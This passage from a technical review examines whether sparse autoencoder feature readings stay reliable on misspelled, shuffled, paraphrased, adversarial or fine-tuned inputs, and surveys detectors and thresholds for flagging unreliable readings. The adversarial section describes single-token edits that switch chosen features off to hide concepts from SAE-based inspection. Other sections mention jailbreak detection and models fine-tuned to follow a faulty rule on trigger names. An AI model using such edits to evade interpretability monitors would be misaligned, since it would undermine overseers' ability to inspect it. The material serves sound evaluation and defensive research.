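At layer 6, the number of different features active somewhere in a story rose almost in proportion to the share of misspelled words, and was nearly 30% higher when every word had a typo. Suresh and colleagues call the extra features spurious and conclude that the model represents concepts the text doesn't contain.

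However, the number of different features active over a whole story can rise while L0, the average number active per token, stays the same. A clean story repeats many words, and each "the" activates much the same features. Typos turn these copies into "hte", "teh" and "thw", which may activate different ones. Suppose two tokens each have 40 active features. If they share 35, there are 45 different features in total. If they share only 20, there are 60, which is a third more, but L0 is still 40.

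The researchers repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B, using a layer 19 SAE with 65,536 features trained on chat logs. They added typos to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. The number of active features rose again, and misspelling 5% of the words lowered the model's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%. On a version of the benchmark designed to exclude memorised questions, misspelling 75% of the words raised the number of active features by up to 10.2% and lowered accuracy from 53.7% to 46.3%.

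The Llama result is harder to interpret than the GPT-2 one. Llama's tokens are often whole words, so a typo can split one token into several, which can cause more features to fire. Llama has also almost certainly seen many typos in training, so it may have a feature that correctly fires on misspelled words. The drop in accuracy doesn't show that the extra features cause the mistakes, because text that is harder to read could cause both.

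In a further experiment that comes closer to testing causation, Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama so that its SAE features on error-filled speech transcripts moved towards the average features on clean versions of the same passages. The fine-tuned model answered 58.3% of questions about the transcripts exactly right, up from 49.5% before fine-tuning. But its score on clean passages rose almost as much, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so most of the improvement may be unrelated to removing features that the errors had activated.

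### Noise and shuffled words

*From Noise to Narrative*, an earlier study by the same group (Suresh, Joseph and colleagues, 2025), used more extreme inputs. Shuffling the individual words of a text activated 81 extra features on average at layer 9 of Pythia 160M. Shuffling small patches of an image activated 38 extra features at layer 6 of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Shuffling larger pieces caused smaller increases. Shuffling keeps all the words and their spelling, so new spellings can't explain the increase in Pythia.

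They also gave CLIP's image model 1.3 million images of random noise and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. They then interpreted each feature by finding the ordinary photographs that activated it most. For many features, the top 16 photographs had closely related labels. Some features, especially in the early and middle layers, could also steer the model. In one test, adding such a feature's decoder direction made the model assign the feature's label to all 32 unrelated images.

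Noise therefore moves CLIP's activations along directions that are meaningful for photographs. This could happen because the model represents objects in the noise, or because the noise varies in some simpler property. For example, a direction for stripes could pick out photographs of zebras even if the model never represented a zebra when it processed noise. The features also varied between training runs. Two sets of SAEs shared 35% of their concepts in the first three layers, 14% at layers 5 and 6, and 25% in later layers.

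### Does the model infer these concepts?

As with a steering vector, we can't tell from the sparse code alone whether an extra feature fires because the model has inferred a concept or because the activation happens to overlap with the feature's encoder direction. The feature may also be firing correctly on the altered text. For example, swapping two letters turns "form" into "from", which should activate a feature for "from".

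Subtracting the feature's contribution $f_i d_i$ from the activation may not show whether the concept was present. If later layers respond to the direction $d_i$, the subtraction will change the output either way.

A better experiment would change the SAE's training data and keep the model fixed. It would train a second SAE on the same model, with misspellings in half of the training text, and match it to the first in L0 and FVU on clean text. Both SAEs would then receive identical activations from misspelled stories, but these activations would be out-of-distribution only for the first. If the extra features are mistakes by the first SAE, the second should encode these activations without them. If the model does infer the concepts, the second SAE should also have features for them that fire at the same tokens.

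The comparison should count features per token. It also needs a third SAE, trained on clean text from a different random start, because SAEs trained on the same data learn partly different features. Disagreements would count as evidence only if they exceed those between the two clean-text SAEs.

A second test uses the model's predictions. Suppose a feature for fire becomes active on a misspelled story that contains no fire. If the model has inferred fire, it should give words such as "smoke" a higher probability than it does in the correctly spelled version, and subtracting the feature's contribution should remove the increase. If there is no increase, the model is probably not using the concept, at least for that prediction.

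The noise experiment resembles half of this design, because its SAEs were trained on noise, so noise was in-distribution for them. The other half would encode the same noise images with an SAE trained on photographs and check whether features for the same objects activate in both kinds of SAE.

Suresh and colleagues have some evidence that SAE features matter for a model's errors. They asked the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2B to summarise 1,006 articles and scored how far each summary departed from its source. The features active on the article at layer 11 predicted about 27% of the variance in these scores. For the 252 worst summaries, setting ten of those features to zero lowered the average score from 0.91 to 0.72, where 1 is the worst possible. But these summaries had little room to get worse, so almost any disturbance could lower their average score. The drop should be compared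 with the effect of setting ten random features to zero. The articles were also ordinary text, so even a convincing result would not show that the extra features on typos or noise are real.

### Features that go silent

The typo study counted active features, so it did not use TopK or BatchTopK SAEs. In a TopK SAE, each new feature displaces an old one, so a disturbance that adds features to a ReLU code can remove correct features from a TopK code.

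Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens when someone rewrites a text without changing its meaning. They had GPT-4o paraphrase short web texts and reviewed the results by hand. The sensitivity of a feature is the probability that it stays active on the paraphrase, given that it was active on the original:

$$S_i = P\left(f_i(x') > 0 \mid f_i(x) > 0\right).$$

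One experiment at layer 8 of GPT-2 small compared an SAE with 3,072 features and $k = 32$ to one with 12,288 features and $k = 128$. For rare features, which fire on between 0.5% and 5% of activations, sensitivity fell from 0.65 in the smaller SAE to 0.585 in the larger one. On a bigger set of held-out texts, the larger SAE scored only 0.467. Common features, which fire on at least half of activations, stayed above 0.95 in both SAEs.

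To find the cause, they trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of $k$. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, while changing the width made almost no difference. Reconstruction improved as $k$ grew, so an SAE chosen for its low FVU may detect rare features less reliably.

Features near the cutoff are the most likely to drop out when text is paraphrased. A feature's margin is the amount by which its score exceeds that of the strongest rejected feature, and the feature drops out when a paraphrase pushes this difference below zero. Huang and colleagues sorted the selected features by margin into eight groups of almost equal size. In the group closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% in the farthest group. Averaged over all eight groups, a paraphrase replaced about 51%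 of the top 128 features. Some of these features had scores of zero or less, so the ReLU would have set them to zero anyway.

These rates may not apply to ordinary readings. Huang and colleagues trained the SAEs on activations of single tokens but measured sensitivity on the average activation of up to 64 tokens. Such an average is an unusual input for these SAEs. Averaging also weakens features that appear at only one or two tokens, which could push them towards the cutoff.

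The effect also varies between models. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, sensitivity for rare features was 0.987 in a small SAE and 0.929 in a large one. In Gemma 2 9B, it was 0.672 and 0.647 in two SAEs with the same $k$ and different widths.

A feature that stops firing on a paraphrase isn't always a mistake, because some rare features respond to a particular word or sentence structure that the paraphrase may remove. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the lost features correspond to lost concepts. One could test this by labelling whether each version of a text contains the concept, and counting a failure only if the feature stops firing while its concept remains.

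#### Changes in context

The text surrounding a request can change its features even when the words of the request stay the same. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) tested 27 public SAEs on eight language models with 1,000 prompts. They added irrelevant context, wrapped the prompt in a different format, or made small edits to its punctuation and wording. They compared feature strengths at the same token before and after the change, and kept the features with large changes that repeatedly went in the same direction.

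In all 27 SAEs, added context and new formats changed the selected features more than the small edits did. The difference was 0.87 times an SAE's average change. On new variants of a prompt, the selected features moved in the expected direction 95.2% of the time, compared with 75.8% for random features from the same candidate pool.

Mei and Ma counted increases as well as decreases, so their study doesn't measure how often features stop activating. Not all the changes are errors. When an unrelated sentence precedes a request, the model may carry information about that sentence to later tokens, and a faithful SAE's features should reflect it. But the changes still affect anything that relies on the features. In two models, these transformations changed between 4.2% and 9.5% of the decisions made by linear safety classifiers trained on SAE features.

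Someone comparing two prompts should keep the context and format identical. Otherwise, a difference in the features may come entirely from the context or format rather than the request.

### Unseen classes and artificial vectors

It is easier to control what an SAE is trained on with images. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, used DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, to embed Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, and trained SAEs on the embeddings. For each class, they looked for a group of features that were all active on images of that class but not all active on other images.

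In one test, they removed the tench, a kind of fish, from the SAEs' training data. DINOv3 stayed the same, so only the SAEs were unfamiliar with tench images. The researchers scored detection by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that really show tench) and recall (the share of tench images flagged):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

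| SAE | F1 with tench in training | F1 with tench held out |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| ReLU | 0.87 | 0.74 |

A single TopK feature reached 0.98 when the training data included tench. When tench was left out, the SAEs could still detect many tench images through combinations of features learned from other classes. The ReLU SAE had a precision of 0.94 but a recall of 0.61, so it rarely mistook other images for tench but missed 39% of the tench images. Detection of the other nine classes hardly changed.

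This is good evidence that a dictionary can represent something new by recombining its existing features. But tench is the easiest of the ten classes to separate in DINOv3's embeddings, so results may be worse for other unseen classes. The researchers also needed labelled tench images to find the right combination. Someone reading the code without labels would see only features learned from things such as dogs, churches and golf balls, and would probably not guess from their names that the image showed a fish.

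In the other test, Zhang and colleagues made artificial vectors that pointed in random directions, except that their lengths and their angles to the average embedding were like those of real image embeddings. When these vectors made up 20% of the data, only 2.2% of them activated all the features of any one class. In a similar test with embeddings of Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, the figure was 0.6%.

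These low rates are weak evidence about real unfamiliar images. A random direction in hundreds of dimensions overlaps only slightly with most encoder directions, as in the earlier calculation for steering vectors, whereas a real image tends to share many properties with the training images. As Zhang and colleagues gave more weight to rejecting the artificial vectors when choosing features, the error on real Imagenette images rose from 0.041 to 0.066 for ReLU SAEs and from 0.019 to 0.049 for TopK SAEs. They therefore recommend testing separately whether an SAE rejects unfamiliar vectors, still detects familiar classes and can represent new ones.

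### Better classification on shifted images

SAE features can even be more useful than the original activations on some unfamiliar images. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained SAEs on the outputs of three image models for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. For each model they then trained two linear classifiers on ImageNet, one on the original outputs and one on the SAE features. They tested both classifiers on four shifted datasets with the same classes. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from using SAE features:

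| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | +0.6 | +2.2 | −1.9 |
| New photographs | +0.5 | +2.4 | −2.2 |
| Sketches | +1.2 | +0.3 | −3.4 |
| Natural photographs chosen to be difficult | +3.6 | −2.5 | −2.4 |
| Paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions | −8.8 | −1.8 | −4.1 |

DINOv2 gained a substantial 3.6 points on difficult photographs, from 58.2% to 61.8%. It gained much less on ordinary photographs, so a generally better classifier can't explain the difference. An SAE may discard details that help on the training images but mislead on others. The results are evidence against any general claim that SAE features stop working outside their training distribution.

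Whether an SAE helps seems to depend on both the model and the kind of shift. With an SAE, DINOv2 lost 8.8 points on artistic images, CLIP improved on two of the four shifted datasets, and ResNet got worse on all four. Olson and colleagues suggest that ResNet did badly because it was trained only on ImageNet and its representations are less general.

The classifiers also test a weaker property than most people need when they interpret an SAE. A linear classifier can combine thousands of features, including ones that respond to the wrong thing, as long as they do so consistently. Good accuracy therefore shows that the code still contains information about the class, but not that a person could identify the class from the names of the active features.

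### Adversarial changes to one token

Adversarial text is a harder test because someone has chosen it to make the SAE fail. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. They changed one token in a short text, or added one at the end, and compared the features at the last token before and after the edit. The texts included news headlines, reviews and harmful requests.

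They defined failure in two ways. For the code as a whole, they measured the overlap between two sets of strongest features. For individual features, they counted a failure when a chosen feature switched on or off. They also had a language model replace one word with a synonym to see how much the features change when nobody is trying to mislead the SAE.

| Goal of the change | Result |
|---|---|
| Make the features differ from the original's | Overlap with the original fell to roughly 20–30% |
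| Make the features match an unrelated text's | Overlap with that text nearly doubled in the best cases |
| Switch chosen features on or off | Succeeded for over 60% of features, and about 90% when switching off |
| Switch on the features least active on the original | Consistently failed |
| Replace a word with a synonym | Overlap with the original was 66–73%, and no chosen feature switched |

Li and colleagues suspect that the fourth goal failed because many of those features were dead, meaning that no input activates them. Even a harmless synonym replacement changes about 30% of the strongest features, so an overlap below 100% is normal. But the adversarial changes affected far more of them, and also switched individual features that synonyms did not.

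To check whether the adversarial changes had altered the model's own representation, Li and colleagues trained linear probes to detect one broad property of each dataset, such as whether a request was harmful. The probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often after the changes. The researchers conclude that the changes mostly affected the SAE and left the model's representation largely intact.

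That conclusion is only partly justified. A probe for harmfulness can give the same output even when much else in the activation has changed. In a text of 10 to 20 tokens, even one new token can alter the meaning, and a faithful SAE should then activate different features. A more direct test would compare how far each activation moved with how much its code changed, and measure the reconstruction error before and after. If the activation barely moved but its code changed greatly, the SAE is fragile. If both changed and the reconstruction stayed accurate, the new code may simply reflect a change in the model's representation of the text.

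The adversarial tokens were chosen to change SAE features, not to fool the probes, so this experiment also doesn't show that probes are more robust than SAEs. Li and colleagues caution that their results are not a verdict against SAEs, and they propose using such tests to find and filter out unreliable features. The results do show that when a writer has a reason to hide a concept, the absence of its feature doesn't prove that the concept is absent from the text.

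### Reading a fine-tuned model with a base model's SAE

Early tests of base-model SAEs on fine-tuned models were encouraging. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that SAEs trained on base models reconstructed the chat versions' activations surprisingly well for Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but not for the first-generation Gemma 2B. The SAEs also did poorly on the less than 1% of activations with unusually large norms, such as those at the start token. Lieberum and colleagues later found further evidence of transfer in Gemma 2 9B.

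The Gemma 2B exception affects the summarisation experiment above, which applied public Gemma 2B SAEs to the instruction-tuned version of that model. The regression's predictions of unfaithful summaries are still valid, because it was trained on labelled examples and tested on new ones. But if the SAEs came from the base model, their features may not mean the same thing in the instruction-tuned model, and the feature names would need to be checked again.

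An SAE trained only on a base model may reconstruct a fine-tuned model's activations well and still lack features for concepts that fine-tuning added. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They found features specific to the chat model, including some for false information, personal questions and different reasons to refuse. An SAE with no feature for one of these concepts would have to leave it out or represent it with features learned from something else.

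Anyone testing transfer should separate the effect of the new weights from the effect of the new text. Chat models usually read conversations with special formatting, which may be unfamiliar to the SAE even in the base model. Running both models on both kinds of text separates the two. These invented FVU values, all computed with the same ordinary mean, show how:

| Text | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
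|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Formatted conversations | 0.30 | 0.33 |

The base model's FVU rises from 0.22 on web text to 0.30 on conversations, so the format alone adds 0.08. The total rise from the base model on web text to the fine-tuned model on conversations is 0.11, and someone who made only that comparison might attribute all of it to fine-tuning.

An average FVU can also hide an important change that affects few activations. Suppose each activation is at a squared distance of 200 from the mean, and fine-tuning adds a component with a squared length of 10 to 1% of them. If the SAE misses this component completely, and the component is perpendicular to the existing error, FVU rises by 0.05 on those activations but only 0.0005 overall.

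As with a steering vector, it is therefore better to measure how well the SAE reconstructs the change itself. Let $h_{\text{base}}$ and $h_{\text{ft}}$ be the two models' activations at the same token of the same text. The share of the change that the SAE misses is

$$\frac{\left\|\,(h_{\text{ft}} - h_{\text{base}}) - W_{\text{dec}}\left[f(h_{\text{ft}}) - f(h_{\text{base}})\right]\right\|_2^2}{\|h_{\text{ft}} - h_{\text{base}}\|_2^2} .$$

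A value near 0 means the difference between the two codes accounts for nearly all of the change from fine-tuning at that token. A value of 1 or more means the codes describe the change no better than assuming no change, even if both activations have a normal FVU.

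## Detecting when a reading should not be trusted

Researchers can sometimes compare a fine-tuned model with its base, or a misspelled story with the original, but often they have only one unusual activation and the features the SAE lists for it. They can still compute several warning signs and compare them with values recorded on ordinary text. Most of these signs show only that an activation is unusual. Few studies have tested whether they also show that its features are wrong.

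### Warning signs

| Sign | Suspicious values | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| FVU of one activation | High | Large errors on very long activations |
| L0 | High or low | Anything, if the SAE is a TopK SAE |
| Activation norm | High or low | Unusual directions with a normal length |
| Rarely used features | More or stronger than usual | Common features that fire spuriously |

FVU can be misleading for a single activation because it divides the squared error by that activation's squared distance from the stored mean. Suppose the squared distance is usually 200 and the squared error is usually 30, which gives an FVU of 0.15. An activation with a squared distance of 40 and the usual error has an FVU of 0.75, although the reconstruction is no worse than usual. An activation with a squared distance of 2,000 and a squared error of 120 has an FVU of 0.06, although its error is four times the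 usual size. Both cases can be detected by comparing the activation's squared error with the squared errors stored with the baseline.

In a TopK SAE, L0 is not useful for judging whether to trust a reading, and a feature's margin over the cutoff is a better sign. Huang and colleagues found that, across seven layers of GPT-2, this margin predicted which features would drop out after a paraphrase, with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.85. The margin also has the advantage of applying to one feature rather than to the whole activation.

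One way to look for rarely used features is to count the active features that never fired on trusted data. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this count along with many other detectors. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned others. They gave the detectors easy questions with the first set of names as examples of normal behavior, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the faulty-rule prompts among hard questions. No detector worked across all the models and tasks. The detectors also tended to fail on the same tasks, so combining them may help less than one would hope.

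If the calibration set is small, some ordinary features will look new because they never fired in it. A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 has a 37% chance of never firing in 100,000 calibration tokens. If a dictionary has 1,000 such features, about 370 will not fire during calibration, and about one in 270 ordinary tokens will later activate one of them.

### Setting a threshold

The simplest threshold is a quantile of the scores on ordinary text. If 1% of ordinary prompts score above it, about 1% of new ordinary prompts should raise a false alarm, whatever the distribution of scores. A threshold of three standard deviations above the mean gives a predictable false alarm rate only if the scores are roughly normal. Errors and norms often aren't, because a few extreme tokens dominate them.

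One can also turn a score into a conformal p-value. With $n$ calibration scores, of which $m$ are at least as high as the new one,

$$p = \frac{m + 1}{n + 1} .$$

An alarm at $p \leq 0.01$ needs at least 99 calibration prompts, and many more to be reliable. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows how to use calibration data to put an upper confidence bound on a detector's false alarm rate at every threshold.

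The calibration set has to be free of outliers. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that they often make the alarm fire too rarely. If 5% of the calibration prompts are unusual and have the highest scores, a threshold at the 98th percentile falls among their scores, and the alarm would miss about three in five similar prompts.

The threshold must also suit the unit being reviewed, such as a token or a whole prompt. Suppose 1% of ordinary tokens exceed the threshold. If tokens were independent, over 99% of ordinary 500-token prompts would raise at least one alarm. Calibrating on the highest score in each prompt avoids this, as long as the calibration prompts are about as long as the new ones.

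### The energy score

Suresh and colleagues combine reconstruction error and rare features in what they call an energy score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{s} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,\log\frac{1 - p_i}{p_i} .$$

The first term divides the squared error by $s$, the median squared error on the SAE's training data, so this term is about 1 for a typical activation. The second term multiplies each feature's strength by a weight that depends on $p_i$, the share of training activations on which the feature fires. The weight is large for rare features, zero for a feature that fires half the time, and negative for features that fire more often.

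Suppose $s$ is 30, an activation has a squared error of 45, and three features are active:

| Part of the score | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 45 / 30 | 1.5 |
| Strength 4, fires on 20% of activations | 4 × log(0.8 / 0.2) | 5.5 |
| Strength 2, fires on 0.1% | 2 × log(0.999 / 0.001) | 13.8 |
| Strength 3, fires on 60% | 3 × log(0.4 / 0.6) | −1.2 |
| Total | | 19.6 |

The rare feature contributes most of the total despite being the weakest. Doubling the error would add only 1.5.

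In the typo experiment on a small GPT-2, the mean score at layer 6 was 527.9 for clean stories and 568.7 when half the words had typos. Suresh and colleagues also measured how well several scores separated clean from misspelled stories. The Mahalanobis distance in this comparison is the distance from the mean of ordinary activations, scaled by how much they vary in each direction. These are the AUROCs:

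| Score | 20% of words misspelled | 80% of words misspelled |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The energy score did best in both cases, although the Mahalanobis distance did nearly as well and doesn't require an SAE. The energy score also varies with style. Shakespeare averaged 600.4, higher than the stories with typos in half their words, and modern poetry averaged 558.0. In Llama 3.1 8B, misspelling 80% of the words raised the mean score from 771.8 to 858.9, but the scores of clean and misspelled stories overlapped more than in GPT-2.

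All of these scores are averages over a whole text, which removes much of the variation between tokens, so they don't show that the score can identify a single unreliable token. Suresh and colleagues also didn't test whether high-scoring texts have more wrongly named features.

Taken as written, the formula also gives reconstruction error very little weight. If a typical error term is about 1 and the mean score on clean stories is 528, the feature term must supply nearly all of the score. Error alone could explain the 41-point rise only if it became about 40 times larger. The feature term also grows with the length of the activation vector, because it uses feature strengths. Standardising each term on ordinary text before adding them would help the score respond to both.

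Suresh and colleagues tried to separate successful from unsuccessful jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to comply with harmful requests, using only the number of extra active features. Their one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around examples of one kind, was 67.8% accurate. This is better than guessing but too inaccurate to use for deciding whether to trust a reading.

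### Falling back when FVU is high

One study has tested whether an alarm on FVU prevents harm. *Beyond Interpretability* steers CLIP's image embeddings by multiplying the active features by $\gamma$, decoding the change and adding $\lambda$ times the result. With $\alpha = \lambda(\gamma - 1)$, $b$ for the decoder bias and $e(x)$ for the SAE's error, the steered embedding is

$$x + \alpha(x - b) - \alpha\,e(x) .$$

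The middle term moves the image away from the average image, which is the intended effect. The last term is an unwanted residual, and its length is

$$\alpha\,\sqrt{\mathrm{FVU}(x)}\;\|x - \mu\|_2 ,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean training embedding. With an FVU of 0.21, the residual is 0.46 times as long as $\alpha(x - \mu)$. With an FVU of 1.93, it is 1.39 times as long. The proposition follows almost directly from the definition of FVU, and it gives the size of the residual but not its effect on classification.

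The researchers trained one TopK SAE on unlabelled images from CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and CUB-200, which contains bird photographs. They then applied it to these datasets and six new ones. Their gate leaves CLIP unmodified on any image whose FVU exceeds a threshold. The table uses the 99th percentile of FVU on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet training images, and gives accuracy in percent:

| Test images | Unmodified CLIP | Always steered | With gate | Share steered |
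|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 64.6 | 100% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.6 | 59.7 | 58.7 | 98.6% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 51.8 | 48.8 | 51.8 | 0.6% |
| Aircraft | 24.9 | 18.6 | 24.9 | 0.1% |
| Food101 | 80.7 | 81.1 | 80.7 | 0.9% |
| Flower102 | 63.7 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 22.7% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 78.5 | 79.7 | 78.8 | 23.8% |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.8 | 45.8 | 51.9 | 7.0% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 31.6 | 30.8 | 31.6 | 85.5% |

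The gate prevented losses of about six points on aircraft and scenes and three on birds, mostly by switching steering off for nearly the whole dataset. It also gave up most of the gain on Caltech101. An SAE trained on aircraft images would have raised accuracy on aircraft to 27.7%, so the gate avoids the harm from a badly matched SAE without recovering the benefit of a good one. An SAE can also reconstruct images poorly when its training data included the same subject, as with birds, where the average FVU was 1.93.

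Low FVU did not always mean that steering was safe. On EuroSAT, when a stricter threshold limited steering to the 54% of images with the lowest FVU, accuracy fell to 30.4%, below both the unmodified model and steering every image. The differences are small, and at least one comparison in the study is unreliable. On Tiny-ImageNet, the loosest threshold left only 0.66% of images unsteered, but accuracy was 1.09 points lower than with steering everything. Leaving those images unsteered could change accuracy by at most 0.66 points, so the two figures must come from different settings.

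### Detecting unfamiliar images

Other methods look for unusual combinations of features instead of using reconstruction error. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on several layers of ImageNet classifiers and stored the mean code for each class. Their detector computes the cosine similarity between a new image's code and the mean code of the predicted class, averages it over the layers, and flags the image if the average is too low.

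They compared it with seven established detectors on eight datasets of unfamiliar images. The table gives average results for two classifiers, a vision transformer (ViT) and ResNet-50. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better.

| Detector | What it uses | ViT AUROC | ViT FPR95 | ResNet AUROC | ResNet FPR95 |
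|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAID (the SAE detector) | Sparse codes | 0.924 | 26.4% | 0.896 | 30.5% |
| MDS | Mahalanobis distance | 0.894 | 35.2% | 0.740 | 57.8% |
| ViM | Activations and class scores | 0.893 | 36.0% | 0.893 | 29.3% |
| RMDS | Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.890 | 35.8% | 0.856 | 40.3% |
| SHE | Similarity to stored patterns | 0.889 | 33.9% | 0.875 | 42.7% |
| KNN | Nearest training images | 0.874 | 37.1% | 0.872 | 34.1% |
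| MLS | Highest class score | 0.753 | 87.6% | 0.872 | 40.3% |
| EBO | All class scores | 0.708 | 90.5% | 0.871 | 40.0% |

The SAE detector clearly leads on the transformer and roughly ties with ViM on ResNet-50. Most of the lead comes from images that look very different from ImageNet photographs, such as handwritten digits, clothing icons, medical scans and textures. On the other four datasets, its average AUROC is 0.873, against 0.870 for RMDS. On the hardest of these, the SAE detector accepts 84% of the unfamiliar images as familiar.

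Karmacharya and colleagues also named each feature from the ImageNet photographs that activated it most, then used a vision-language model to check whether the names of the strongest features fitted new images. The names fitted familiar images more often than unfamiliar or altered ones, especially in later layers. This is direct evidence that readings get worse on unfamiliar images. Whether a low similarity score identifies the particular images with bad readings remains untested.

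An unfamiliar image can also produce a plausible code. Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) found in *Sparsity as a Key* that when a classifier mistakes an unfamiliar image for a known class, the image activates that class's core features, but less strongly than real members do. Nature photographs misclassified as plant pots activated the plant pot features and almost no rosehip features, so someone reading the feature names would make the same mistake as the classifier.

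Oh and colleagues compare how strength is distributed across the core features. On a vision transformer, their detector had the lowest average FPR95 of the 13 methods tested (41.0%, against 43.4% for RMDS) and the second-best AUROC. On another architecture, RMDS was better on both measures.

#### A control with random features

A detector that uses SAE codes may work even if the SAE's features are not meaningful. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on AlphaEarth and Tessera, which represent each ten-metre patch of land by a vector computed from satellite data. They fitted a linear model to predict canopy height in some regions and applied it to others. Their warning sign was the distance from each new patch to its five nearest training patches, measured between either the original vectors or the SAE codes.

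With AlphaEarth, the SAE distance ranked the model's errors better than the original distance in 77 of 88 tests, with a median gain of 0.17 in rank correlation. An untrained random code with the same size and sparsity beat the original distance in 75 tests, with a median gain of 0.19. With Tessera, the gain was 0.21 for the trained SAE and only 0.07 for the random code. For predicting elevation, the SAE gave almost no gain with either AlphaEarth or Tessera.

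On AlphaEarth, sparsity helped but learning the dictionary did not. Neither image study lists an untrained sparse code among its baselines, so their detectors may not need learned features either. A detector that doesn't need them can still be useful, but its success isn't evidence that the feature names mean anything.

Benson and colleagues recommend computing both distances. When they held out Europe, 797 of 6,910 patches were too unfamiliar by one distance but not the other, and those patches are a natural place to start checking. They also point out that a distance can rank errors well without providing a good threshold.

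### What an alarm on error misses

Flagging activations with high reconstruction error catches those the SAE can't reconstruct, but misses those it reconstructs well from the wrong features. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that a linear autoencoder can have zero error on points arbitrarily far from its training data, and reports similar failures in nonlinear ones. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) therefore advises against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal.

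SAEs can fail in the same way. The toy SAE with a formality feature rebuilds the activation (10, 300) exactly, even though ordinary activations lie near (10, 0). The norm and the energy score would both flag this activation, but both could miss one of normal length that the SAE rebuilds from common but misleading features, as it can with a steering vector.

Conversely, a high error doesn't always change the reading of a particular feature. Suppose an activation has a squared distance of 200 from the mean and a squared error of 30, which gives an FVU of 0.15. It then gains a component with a squared length of 170 that is perpendicular to its difference from the mean, to the existing error and to every encoder direction. The FVU rises to 200/370, or 0.54, but every feature's strength stays the same.

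One can check how much a particular feature depends on what the SAE failed to explain. With $w_i$ for its encoder direction,

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \hat{x} + w_i \cdot e(x) .$$

If a feature's pre-activation is 9, its threshold is 3 and the reconstruction error contributes 1, the remaining 8 is enough for the feature to fire on the reconstruction too. If the error contributes 7, the remaining 2 is below the threshold, so the reading depends on the part of the activation that the autoencoder didn't explain. Some contribution from the error is normal, so one should compare it with the usual value on ordinary texts where the feature fires. If the contribution is small, a high FVU is no particular reason to doubt the feature, though the feature could still be wrong.

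### False alarms and base rates

How many alarms are correct depends on how common the problem is. Suppose 50 of 10,000 texts are badly misspelled and the rest are clean. Applying the detection rates that Suresh and colleagues report for stories with 80% of their words misspelled gives:

| Threshold, in standard deviations above the mean | Misspelled texts caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
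|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1,473 | 3% |
| 2 | 50 | 229 | 18% |
| 3 | 44 | 20 | 69% |

With equal numbers of clean and misspelled stories, a threshold of two standard deviations has the highest accuracy, 98.8% compared with 94.2% at three. When misspelled texts are rare, raising the threshold to three removes over 200 false alarms but misses about six more misspelled texts. The better choice depends on how much work it takes to investigate an alarm and how much harm a missed text does. Even a correct alarm here means only that the text is misspelled, so the share of alarms that point to a wrong reading may be lower than the share that are correct.

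A practical check could go as follows:

1. **Collect ordinary prompts.** Use several thousand, prepared in the same way as for the SAE's baseline, and remove anything suspicious.
2. **Score each prompt.** Record the highest FVU, norm and rare-feature score among its tokens, plus the highest L0, or the highest sum of feature strengths for a TopK SAE. Score first tokens separately, and add alarms for low values where they matter.
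3. **Divide the false alarms.** To keep the total at or below 1% with four alarms, set each at the 99.75th percentile. This gives at most about 100 false alarms per 10,000 ordinary prompts. With 4,000 calibration prompts, only ten lie above each threshold, so the actual rate could easily be a third higher or lower.
4. **Test the thresholds.** Measure false alarms on new ordinary prompts, and detection on unusual prompts where someone has checked whether the important features are right. If the alarms catch 40 of 50 bad readings among 10,000 prompts and raise 100 false alarms, 40 of 140 alarms are correct.
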